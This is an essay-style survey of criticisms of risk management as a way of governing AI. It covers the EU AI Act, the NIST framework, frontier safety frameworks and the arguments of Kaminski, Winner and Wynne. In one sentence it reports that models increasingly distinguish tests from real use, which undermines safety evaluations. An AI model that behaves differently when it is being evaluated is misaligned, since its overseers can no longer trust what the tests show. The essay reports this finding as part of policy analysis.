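# Critiques of Risk Management as a Framework for AI Safety

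## The three steps of risk management and their place in AI policy

Risk management is a procedure for dealing with harms before they occur. The people responsible for an activity identify the harms it could cause, estimate how probable and severe each one is, and reduce them to a level they accept. The idea developed alongside insurance and statistics, and regulators of chemicals, medicines and nuclear plants organized their institutions around it. Since the early 2020s it has also become the usual way of governing artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act and the US government's voluntary guidance to companies both contain versions of it, and the largest AI developers follow another version when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

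Lawyers call law that requires or uses this procedure, usually before harm occurs, "risk regulation". Lawmakers can use it alongside or instead of bans, individual rights and liability (the rules under which an injured person can sue). Critics of the procedure argue that it presents political choices as technical ones, overlooks harms that nobody can measure or has thought of, and leads people to fix systems without considering whether to use them. Other writers think the problem is that AI developers do too little risk management.

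### What happens at each step

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), a legal analysis of the 2021 draft of the EU law, takes many of its definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards.

Identification is the search for hazards, or potential sources of harm. Assessors start from whatever information they have, such as catalogues of known risks, databases of past incidents, and scenarios they think up themselves. They list the hazards they find, and the remaining steps cover only those.

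In the second step they estimate two things for each item, the probability that the harm occurs and its severity, meaning how bad it would be. Schuett defines risk as the combination of the two. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability × severity

If severity is in euros and probability is per year, their product is the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run. The probability depends on who is exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once it begins. Assessors may work from records or use tools such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with probabilities attached to the links between them. They then give each hazard a figure, or at least a rank such as "high" or "low", which puts the hazards in order of priority.

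Mitigation lowers one of the two factors. Schuett describes an order of preference, using the example of a language model that produces toxic text. The developer should first change the system itself, for instance by training it further. If that is not enough, the developer should add a safeguard, such as an output filter, and finally inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The risk that remains after these steps, and that someone knowingly accepts, is the residual risk.

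The three-step description leaves implicit the judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Schuett calls this judgement "risk evaluation" and treats it as separate from estimation. If the risk is acceptable, the provider records the decision and ends the process. Otherwise, the provider adds measures and estimates the risk again. On Schuett's reading of the draft, a provider who cannot reach an acceptable level must halt development and deployment. Even an exact estimate cannot settle what is acceptable, because willingness to expose people to a one-in-a-thousand risk depends on what they stand to gain and on who decides. Schuett found that providers had to weigh risks against benefits with no guidance from the draft and no agreed thresholds in the ethics literature.

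### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a company sells an AI system that ranks job applicants for employers. Its assessors draw up the following table. All the figures are invented.

| Harm | Probability per year | Severity | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 0.2 | €50,000 | €10,000 |
| Leak of applicants' data | 0.02 | €2,000,000 | €40,000 |
| Discriminatory ranking | not settled | (blank) | (blank) |

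The outage is ten times as likely as the leak, but the leak is the larger risk because it is forty times as severe. Now an engineer proposes a security fix that costs €15,000 and halves the probability of a leak, from 0.02 to 0.01. The expected loss from leaks falls from €40,000 to €20,000, so the fix pays for itself within the first year. Spending the same €15,000 on preventing outages would not pay for itself in that year even if it eliminated them, since they cost only €10,000 a year on average. This example shows the procedure at its best, because without it the company might well have spent its money on outages, which happen more often.

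The calculation does not settle whether the company should accept the remaining risk. The residual expected loss of €20,000 from leaks is an average. In almost every year the loss will be zero, but in a rare year it will be €2 million and many strangers will have lost control of their data.

Discriminatory ranking is on the list, and it is a realistic risk. In 2014 Amazon built a recruitment program and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of the successful ones from men. The next year its team noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of women's colleges. Amazon decided not to use it. Margot Kaminski's law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) uses the case to show how one flaw in the data affects every applicant. The assessors in the example do not know what to write in the severity column for this risk. An applicant who never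 got an interview may have lost a career or an afternoon, and may never learn that anything happened. So the assessors leave the severity blank. Without it they cannot calculate an expected loss, so a measure against discrimination has no expected saving to compare with that of the security fix.

Other harms are missing from the table because the assessors did not think of them or did not count them as harms.

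### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk in the narrow sense from what he called unmeasurable uncertainty. An insurer with thousands of fire records can calculate the chance that a given house burns down. A merchant entering an untried business can list what might go wrong but has no well-founded probabilities for any of it. Economists now call the merchant's situation Knightian uncertainty.

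A second vocabulary, which the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made famous, concerns which harms are on the list rather than the numbers attached to them. A known unknown is a harm that the assessors have thought of but whose occurrence or size is uncertain. An unknown unknown is a harm that none of them has thought of, so it has no row in the table above. Kaminski mentions both vocabularies in a single footnote, and writers often conflate them, but they describe different failures. Every row of the table is a known unknown. The outage may also be a risk in Knight's narrow sense, if the company has years of server logs. If the assessors add a row for applicants who learn to write résumés that fool the system, that harm is no longer an unknown unknown. But because the product is new, they have no frequency to put in the second column, and that is Knightian uncertainty.

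The formula suits the first situation well. Under Knightian uncertainty, assessors can still use it if they supply a number from judgement and remember that it is a judgement. They cannot use it for an unknown unknown, because they have no numbers to multiply.

### Where the procedure governs AI

The most detailed legal version is Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among these, so the company in the example would have to comply. According to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, then estimates and evaluates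 the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also evaluates risks using evidence gathered after the product goes on sale. It then adopts measures such that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The law thus makes the implicit step of judging acceptability explicit, but this wording does not specify who makes the judgement.

Two of the changes between the draft and the final Act narrowed the provider's task. The first changed the scope from foreseeable risks to reasonably foreseeable ones. The second, in paragraph 3, requires the provider to consider only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed that limit during the negotiations, and Schuett pointed out at the time that it would reduce the set of risks providers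 are responsible for.

Article 9 does not yet bind anyone. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Legislators postponed the dates through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Providers therefore still lack most of the documents that might help them work out what "acceptable" means in practice.

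In the United States the best-known version is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST finalised it in January 2023 at Congress's request, and it is voluntary for companies. It has four functions. "Map" means establishing the context in which a system will operate and the risks that arise there, and "Measure" means analysing and tracking those risks. "Manage" means acting on them, which can mean deploying the system as it is, deploying it with more controls, or taking it out of service. "Govern" covers the staff, responsibilities and habits that the other three depend on. As Kaminski notes, NIST regards setting the level of acceptable risk as a job for others.

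Developers of the most capable models have published their own procedures, called frontier safety frameworks, for assessing and reducing severe risks from those models. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The hazards differ from those in the hiring example, but the steps are recognisable. In 2025, several companies tested whether new models could help a novice make biological weapons. They could not rule this out, and released the models with additional safeguards. The companies had identified a hazard, failed to get a firm estimate of the risk, mitigated it anyway, and accepted the risk that remained. The report also finds that testing has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

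Most such practice is voluntary, but three American states have begun to turn it into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar publication requirement but allows 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A comparable Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

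### The case for risk management

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Kaminski contrasts the criminal case, which focused on the backup driver, with the federal safety investigation, which focused on the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, appeared to have been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and the case ended in 2023 with a guilty plea to endangerment and a sentence of probation. The federal investigators looked at Uber's decisions before the crash. The previous autumn, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, although people who supervise a mostly reliable machine are known to stop paying attention. It had also overridden the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 tests that Volvo later ran. Someone looking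 for hazards could have found both problems before the crash.

Five days before the crash, an Uber operations manager wrote to executives, urging them to bring back the second operator and reduce the fleet. The case supports acting before harm occurs, and it also shows that identifying a hazard achieves little when nobody has to respond to it.

Lawsuits are designed to address harm after it happens, which is too late, and they have further weaknesses when the harm involves AI. A claimant has to show what caused the harm, which is hard because AI systems are often opaque, both technically and legally. It is also hard to call programmers negligent if they could not foresee what the system would do. Expert witnesses are expensive. Many harms are small for each person or have not happened yet. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle someone to sue for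 damages in federal court.

People cannot always tell from their own experience that they have been harmed. Hospitals and insurers in the United States used an algorithm to select patients for extra care, with past treatment costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because of unequal access to care. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that the resulting bias had cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. No patient could have discovered this from their own treatment. Detecting it required an analysis of the whole population, which risk assessors carry out but a court hearing one claim ordinarily does not.

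The other large attraction of risk management is that it matches scrutiny to risk. Without this, regulators would have to inspect a spelling checker as closely as a surgical robot, or inspect neither. The AI Act bans a short list of practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and leaves most others nearly unregulated. Schuett proposes a similar rule for identifying hazards, under which providers must put more effort into foreseeing worse harms.

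### Kaminski's "policy baggage"

Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, finds these arguments "often quite convincing" and has made some of them in earlier work. *Regulating the Risks of AI* objects that their proponents, Kaminski included, had not asked what else lawmakers take on when they treat the harms of AI as risks. Lawmakers who do so adopt a set of tools from environmental, health and safety law, along with the problems those tools caused there. Kaminski calls this the policy baggage of risk regulation.

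1. Regulators start from the assumption that people will use the technology, and set about correcting it. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's word for this, "techno-correctionist".
2. The procedure works best on what people can count. It is easier to set a limit for a toxic chemical than to check that a system is fair, and harms without a number tend to drop out of sight. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify them.
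3. Experts end up making political choices that look technical. When American regulators had to turn animal studies of carcinogens into limits for human food, they settled on a factor of one hundred. It was a number, but they had chosen it on intuition. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, named this pattern the "science charade", and outsiders seldom have the expertise to spot it.
4. Risk regulation copes better with known unknowns than with unknown unknowns. In complex systems a great many tiny failures occur alongside a few enormous ones, so assessors may have good reason to expect a catastrophe and still be unable to say which.
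5. Averages conceal people. Risk analysts long took the adult white man as their standard human being, and a large benefit to the public can outweigh, on paper, a very grave harm to a few.
6. Injured people usually get nothing. A rule meant to prevent harm seldom includes compensation for the harm it fails to prevent.
7. Without lawsuits, regulators lose a source of correction, because new cases no longer show them where the rules fall short. They can revise the rules in cooperation with the companies instead, but then the industry may capture them.

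Kaminski separately criticises AI law for using few of the tools that risk regulation in the broad sense includes, such as bans, licences, recalls and emergency shutdowns. Most of the AI rules Kaminski compared relied instead on impact assessments, in which a company examines its own system and writes up the result. Kaminski calls this risk regulation "lite".

Some of these charges are more fundamental than others. A legislature could answer the sixth and much of the seventh by letting injured people sue, without changing the procedure. The first applies more to how lawmakers have chosen to use risk regulation for AI than to risk regulation itself, since a licensing authority can refuse a licence. The charges about measurement and disguised political choices are the most fundamental, because they arise as soon as someone has to fill in the severity column. Kaminski argues from the history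 of other fields and from a close reading of five AI texts, of which only two, the EU's data protection regulation and the NIST framework, were in effect in 2023. This is good evidence about how the rules are built, but it could not yet show how many harms they miss.

How strong a criticism is also depends on the purpose of the law in question, and Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation. In the quantitative model, which developed in US agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s, officials measure harms and compare costs with benefits before they act. The second model serves democratic oversight. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US agencies must assess a project's effects and publish the assessment before work begins, so that the public can debate it. In the third model, which spread from a 2005 British government review called the Hampton Report, a regulator scores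 firms or activities by risk and sends inspectors to those with the highest scores. Kaminski sees the AI Act as a descendant of this model. In the fourth, enterprise risk management, a company organises itself to find and reduce risks continually, as in the NIST framework.

The models of risk management share tools, especially the impact assessment, and this causes misunderstanding. Campaigners who ask for an impact assessment often mean a public document that people can dispute. A company may think they mean an internal file, and may argue that its staff would write less candidly if outsiders were going to read it. The "science charade" is mainly a danger of the quantitative model, and publishing the assessment partly remedies it. The environmental model has a different weakness, since an agency can fully disclose a harm and still go ahead. Kaminski expects most AI assessments to stay inside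 companies, and doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when no outsider can check.

Despite these criticisms, Kaminski's article ends by advising lawmakers to keep risk regulation, to use more of its tools than the impact assessment, and to consider adding individual rights and liability, partly because the other legal instruments also fit AI harms poorly. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter summary, makes the same case more bluntly, arguing that regulators who want to address the harms of AI will have to do better than light-touch risk regulation.

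## Identifying harms: how people and politics drop out of the list

Risk assessors estimate and reduce only the harms on their list, so much of the result depends on who writes the list. Some critics argue that describing a wrong one party did to another as an event with a likelihood hides who did it and who was harmed. Others object that governments and companies add and remove harms for political reasons, in documents that look technical.

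### One harm, written twice

In the hiring example the assessors had a row for discriminatory ranking. Companies keep such rows in a file called a risk register, where a fuller version might read like this:

> *Discriminatory ranking.* The system may score applicants from a protected group below equally qualified applicants. Likelihood: medium. Affected population: 40,000 applicants a year. Risk owner: product team.

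Here is the same harm as an applicant might describe it. The names and details are invented.

> In March I applied to be a depot manager at Northfield Logistics. I had run a depot for nine years. Nobody at Northfield read my application, because the ranking program they had bought from Selecta placed me below men with half my experience. Selecta's own tests had shown that the program marked women down, and Selecta sold it anyway. I want Northfield to consider me properly, and I want to know who decided that this was acceptable.

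The applicant names two companies and describes what each did and what Selecta knew at the time. The register mentions only a system that "may score" people. It does name a risk owner, but that person's job is to keep the risk low, which is different from having to answer for a wrong.

The argument that risk management depersonalises harm starts from the form of such an entry, which describes what may happen. Assessors consider the women whom the program has already marked down only as evidence of how likely the harm is.

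An entry also combines different people's gains and losses into one total. Suppose the assessors get past their difficulty with the severity column and value a lost interview at €1,000. If 300 women lose an interview each year because of the program, the expected loss is €300,000. If the program also saves employers €500,000 in recruiters' time, the benefits exceed the losses by €200,000. The total would be the same if the women had saved the money, but here the employers gain and the women lose. Subtracting the losses from the benefits also treats the harm as a fair exchange for the savings, as though the people exposed to it had agreed. Northfield chose to buy the program, but the applicant may not know that it exists.

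An entry of this kind describes an event and its causes, which makes it hard to see who is responsible. It also makes the conflict of interest hard to see. Selecta profits from the program, and Selecta's staff judge how likely and how serious the program's faults are. Anyone reading the grievance would notice this problem, but someone reading the register sees a rating of "medium". The applicant also loses any prospect of redress. If the assessors order a fix, next year's applicants benefit, but the depot manager gets neither an interview nor an apology.

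A company can also redescribe a harm to outsiders as a harm to itself. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (October 2026) announced a draft guide to managing technology risks, including AI, meant to help organisations express those risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms". That aim is sensible for a management guide, since executives have to compare very different threats. But in such an account, the harm to the depot manager would appear only as a possible lawsuit or bad headline for Selecta.

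In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform without success, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for other applicants over forty. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Much of the early argument was about whether a software supplier is answerable to rejected applicants at all, a question that does not come up when estimating a harm's likelihood or severity. The case also shows that grouping people need not erase them as individuals, because each member of a collective action still has a claim.

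### Winner's objection to the word "risk"

The American political theorist Langdon Winner traces much of the trouble to the word "risk" in his essay "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", from *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). The title refers to a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a doll made of tar and sticks to it. Winner uses the tale to advise environmental and consumer campaigners to stay out of debates framed in terms of risk.

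During the 1970s, experts and officials began to redefine as risks what campaigners had called dangers and health hazards. (Winner uses "hazard" in its everyday sense of a danger that someone ought to remove, which is narrower than the sense in safety standards.) Winner argues that if a deep, open pit lies beside children's path to school, people readily agree that whoever is responsible should fill or fence it. If they instead assess the pit's risk, they need to know how many children pass, how often one falls in, how bad the injuries are and what a fence costs. These questions are reasonable, but the pit stays open while people look for the answers.

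The standard of proof rises as well. Researchers commonly accept a finding only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. Winner asks whether officials who apply this convention to policy are treating possibly dangerous practices as "innocent until proven guilty". One of the essay's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an abandoned chemical dump. The geneticist Dante Picciano studied residents for the Environmental Protection Agency and reported that the chemicals might explain much of an apparent increase in chromosome damage. Picciano also urged caution, as a scientist should, because the study lacked a contemporary control group. Winner is troubled that anyone who wants to act on the consequences has to be scrupulous, even though the people who dumped the chemicals may have been reckless.

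Winner's central point is about how people ordinarily use the word "risk". Investors, gamblers and football teams take risks willingly because they hope to gain, but nobody speaks of "taking" a hazard. Campaigners who agree to discuss a risk have therefore conceded, usually without noticing, that the practice they oppose brings some good and that they receive a share of it. Winner compares them to a newcomer in Las Vegas who joins a poker game with stacked cards, and adds that the stacking need not be deliberate.

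This argument is stronger against how people use the formula than against the formula itself, which leaves benefit out. The gambler's sense of risk returns when someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Schuett found that providers would have to weigh risks against benefits to make this judgment under the draft AI Act. At that point it matters a great deal that the depot manager has no stake in Northfield's savings.

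The pit is also an easy case, because anyone walking past can see it. An individual applicant can't see discrimination by a ranking program, and Amazon's team found it only by examining how its program treated many résumés. Calling the problem "discrimination", as Winner would probably advise, makes clear what kind of wrong it is, but detecting it still requires statistical analysis.

Winner accepts the word "risk" for some technologies. In the early years of genetic engineering, nobody knew whether a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory, and "risk" described that uncertainty accurately. By this test, the word fits the possibility that a new AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but not a hiring program that already marks women down. Winner also foresaw that even accurate use of the word could cause a problem. Because the debate on genetic engineering had begun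 with laboratory accidents, regulators might approve any new genetic configuration that posed no substantial, quantifiable risk and never discuss what it means for people to direct their own evolution.

### When reformers adopt the language of danger

In Winner's account, campaigners were partly responsible for this. Fear of injury unites people who disagree about everything else, so reformers learned to present social complaints as threats to health. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906) led to new laws because it described filthy conditions in Chicago's stockyards. Sinclair, a socialist, wrote dozens more books about the evils of capitalism, and none had a comparable effect. Winner calls the strategy a Trojan horse. It backfired when industry responded by weighing costs against benefits and comparing risks. In an advertisement, Mobil Oil pointed out that lawn mowers, bathtubs and stairs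 were dangerous too, and mocked calls for a "risk-free society". Winner had read widely in the literature and could not recall anyone calling for one.

In the autumn of 2023, the Biden administration used the word "safety" to bring together people worried about human extinction and people worried about workers, civil rights and surveillance. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the American research institute Data & Society, warned that the second group would end up with audits, standards and reporting requirements, and would lose the chance to challenge the business of collecting data and weakening workers' bargaining power. As a precedent, he cited the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of the Truman administration, which presented protection from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made lawful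 violence seem legitimate, and reformers turned from ending violence to modernising the police.

Chen wrote two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, so the argument rests on the analogy rather than on later events, which fit it only partly. Chen feared that the order would entrench a bureaucracy, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### Wynne and the questions that officials did not ask

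The British sociologist Brian Wynne has argued for much of his career that industry misunderstood frightened citizens when it told them, as it often did, that they had misjudged the odds. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, revisits the 1970s dispute over nuclear power. Scientists complained that people exaggerated the danger, since radiation from a nuclear plant was less likely to kill them than driving or cycling. The comparison defined the risk narrowly, as deaths from the radiation that plants release in routine operation. It left out illness short of death, damage to the environment, uranium mining, long-lived waste, nuclear weapons and threats to civil liberties. It also considered one plant at a time, although the policy was to build many.

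Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, calls it a serious mistake to assume that any public issue involving risk is a "risk issue". If people's concerns are only about risk, then those who disagree with the risk experts must have misunderstood or rejected the science. But people may have other concerns as well. Someone could accept every official figure about nuclear power and still oppose it because guarding plutonium would mean more police surveillance. Officials who treated that person as ignorant of the figures would be making the mistake Wynne describes.

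These concerns are often about relationships, especially having to depend on institutions that one may not trust. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British authorities restricted sheep farming in Cumbria and blamed the distant reactor for the contamination. Many farmers came to suspect Sellafield, the nuclear reprocessing plant nearby. One farmer Wynne interviewed had a brother who worked there. Believing that Sellafield was partly at fault might damage the local loyalty on which the farmer's family and neighbours relied, but farming friends from further away did believe it. These farmers could learn from a measurement of the sheep's radioactivity whether they were able to sell their animals, but not whom to blame or whether to believe what officials told them.

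According to Wynne, people who recognise that experts cannot foresee everything want institutions to admit the limits of their knowledge, to have a plan for surprises and someone accountable for it, and to allow debate about the technology's purposes. They do not usually demand that the technology be stopped. Risk assessment seldom examines a technology's purposes. Wynne argues that regulators tend to assume a product has social benefits because somebody wants to sell it, so they examine only the risks, even where the public disputes the benefits.

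In *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology*, Wynne (2002) argues that public debate about risk can protect the people who drive innovation. Sociologists had usually regarded such debate as a way of criticising technology. But the debate rests on the assumption that more science will eventually resolve the uncertainties, and reforms that open risk assessment to the public draw attention away from the earlier decisions about what to develop. Wynne says this happens "by default" and does not allege a plot.

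The nuclear example is the best evidence here, because anyone can compare the official definition with the objections and see what is missing. Wynne's account of what the public wants is less certain because it relies on fieldwork with open questions, which is good at uncovering reasons a survey would miss but cannot show how many people hold them. The claim that risk debates divert attention is hard to test, since a debate about anything takes time from something else.

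### Four disputes over what belongs on the list

AI has no agreed equivalent of the nuclear engineers' definition. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that both claim to be about safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered discrimination and bias as well as malfunctioning systems. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang recalls Vice President Kamala Harris asking in 2023 whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they depict, and reads the remark as a question about whose safety counts. Since then, two governments, a company and a group of experts appointed by the European Commission have each answered that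 question.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told the Department of Commerce, through NIST, to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction appears in a section on free speech. The plan's stated reason is that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

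NIST accepted the task but had not finished it more than a year later. In August 2026 the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still had the original text, under a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the deletion among the agency's assignments from the plan. Another assignment on the list is to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with the Communist Party's talking points, so the plan removes one concern about false or slanted political information and adds another.

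The effect of the deletion will depend on how NIST interprets the instruction. The passage in the 2023 text about prioritising diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk will presumably go. But the text also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the instruction to NIST does not mention bias. The framework is voluntary, and American law against discrimination in hiring applies to employers regardless of its contents.

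Meanwhile, NIST has continued to work on other harms. In November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model compared with doing without it. "SI" stands for "superintelligence", which Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* is the term that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

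The public can read the NIST documents and object to what they omit, which is not possible with an unpublished framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised in August, but not published, a separate, voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Earlier in September, Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the testing framework from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group.

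On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said it would help protect citizens and support economic growth. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

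The announcement seems to narrow the institute's remit, which included AI's effects on society when the government founded the institute in 2023. But Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and some of it did not. In July 2025 its researchers published experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults that measured how far conversations with chatbots shifted their political opinions, a subject closer to freedom of speech than to fraud or weapons.

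The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, came out in December 2023 and tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each category and would release only those that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, persuasion was the only category in which the model reached medium.

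The second version, of 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI alone decided to leave out persuasion, which it said it would handle by other means, including its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. The new framework tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible without the model), and either instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in voters' beliefs, however large, would be unlikely to meet the last condition. Measurability is a weaker ground for leaving persuasion out, because the British institute measured short-term changes of opinion three months after the framework was published, although an effect on an election would be much harder to establish.

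The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. Under the third draft, in March 2025, providers would always have to assess some risks but would only have to consider others, including discrimination.

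The legal argument for the shorter list is that the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination does not need an advanced model, as Amazon's 2014 program demonstrated. But the Act's definition also refers to effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it discusses systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the draft was rewriting what legislators had agreed. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, withdrew from the drafting.

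The final code of July 2025 puts four risks on every provider's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They therefore cannot ignore discrimination, but they are the first to decide whether it is systemic.

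The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes using persuasion to distort the beliefs of large populations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own tracked categories three months before the code was published, and then signed it. The company and the European experts were looking at much the same models and research. They disagreed about whether a slow, diffuse political harm belongs on the same list as weapons and cyber-attacks, and no measurement would have resolved that disagreement.

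### Could any list avoid this?

Every way of governing selects some harms and leaves out others. Discrimination law protects only certain characteristics, so an applicant whom a program rejects for using an unusual typeface cannot sue for discrimination, even if the rejection is absurd. People also choose which rights to put on a list of rights. That people choose which harms to list is therefore a poor objection to risk management on its own. A more useful question is whether others could challenge the choice, and here the four cases differ. The drafters of the EU code published successive versions, so opponents could see discrimination move from one list to the other before the text was final. OpenAI's users and the British public learned of the changes after the decision. The White House openly stated its political reasons for the US plan, so critics cannot accuse it of presenting a political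 choice as a technical one. Those reasons may become less visible later if companies adopt the revised NIST framework as a neutral technical document.

By contrast, Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think that people who disagree about AI should use more risk management, because a shared list would let them discuss extinction and discrimination together. They sketch a matrix of likelihood and impact, in which human extinction is improbable but very severe and discrimination is extremely likely but less severe. An organisation can then respond to each risk proportionately by tolerating it, treating it, transferring it to someone else or terminating the activity. They fear that a lack of such engagement would lead to what the German sociologist Ulrich Beck called "organized irresponsibility", a state in which everyone avoids responsibility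 for managing the danger.

Sætra and Danaher's matrix has room for both camps, and the option of terminating the activity addresses the criticism that risk managers can only make repairs. But discrimination fits the matrix badly. Calling something that is already happening "extremely likely" treats it as a forecast, which is what Winner objected to. Nearly any other harm looks small beside extinction, and one of the standard responses to a risk is to "tolerate" it. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some people regard the idea of assessing risks objectively as political, and that the fiercest critics are unlikely to agree on a matrix.

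A grievance also has limits, because it needs a victim who knows about the harm and a culprit to accuse. The American patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over had no way of knowing, and the bias came from unequal access to care, the choice of cost as a proxy, and every hospital and insurer that used the result. Insisting on a single wrongdoer in such a case may mean that nobody does anything. Before a catastrophe, there is no victim to complain. An entry in a register may be the only form available for harms like these, so the depersonalisation argument is strongest where an entry replaces a complaint that somebody could have made.

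Risk law also identifies the companies responsible. The AI Act puts the duty to manage risk on the provider, here Selecta, and authorities can fine a provider that neglects it. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act's rules may complain to the supervising authority, and a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's part in it. Once those rules apply, the depot manager could demand an explanation from Northfield. However, Selecta owes its risk-management duty to the authorities, and the Act does not entitle the applicant to compensation. The applicant would need to use discrimination law to seek money or a second chance at the job.

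One provision partly restores people to the entry. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private organisations must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups face, and how they can complain if the harms occur. The private organisations are those that provide public services and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private logistics company ranking job applicants would not have to do this.

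## Unknown unknowns: harms that no list contains

The officials and companies who argued over discrimination and persuasion all knew what they were leaving out. A risk register also omits any harm that nobody writing it has thought of. Good faith does not prevent these omissions, and public consultation helps only if someone consulted thinks of the missing harm.

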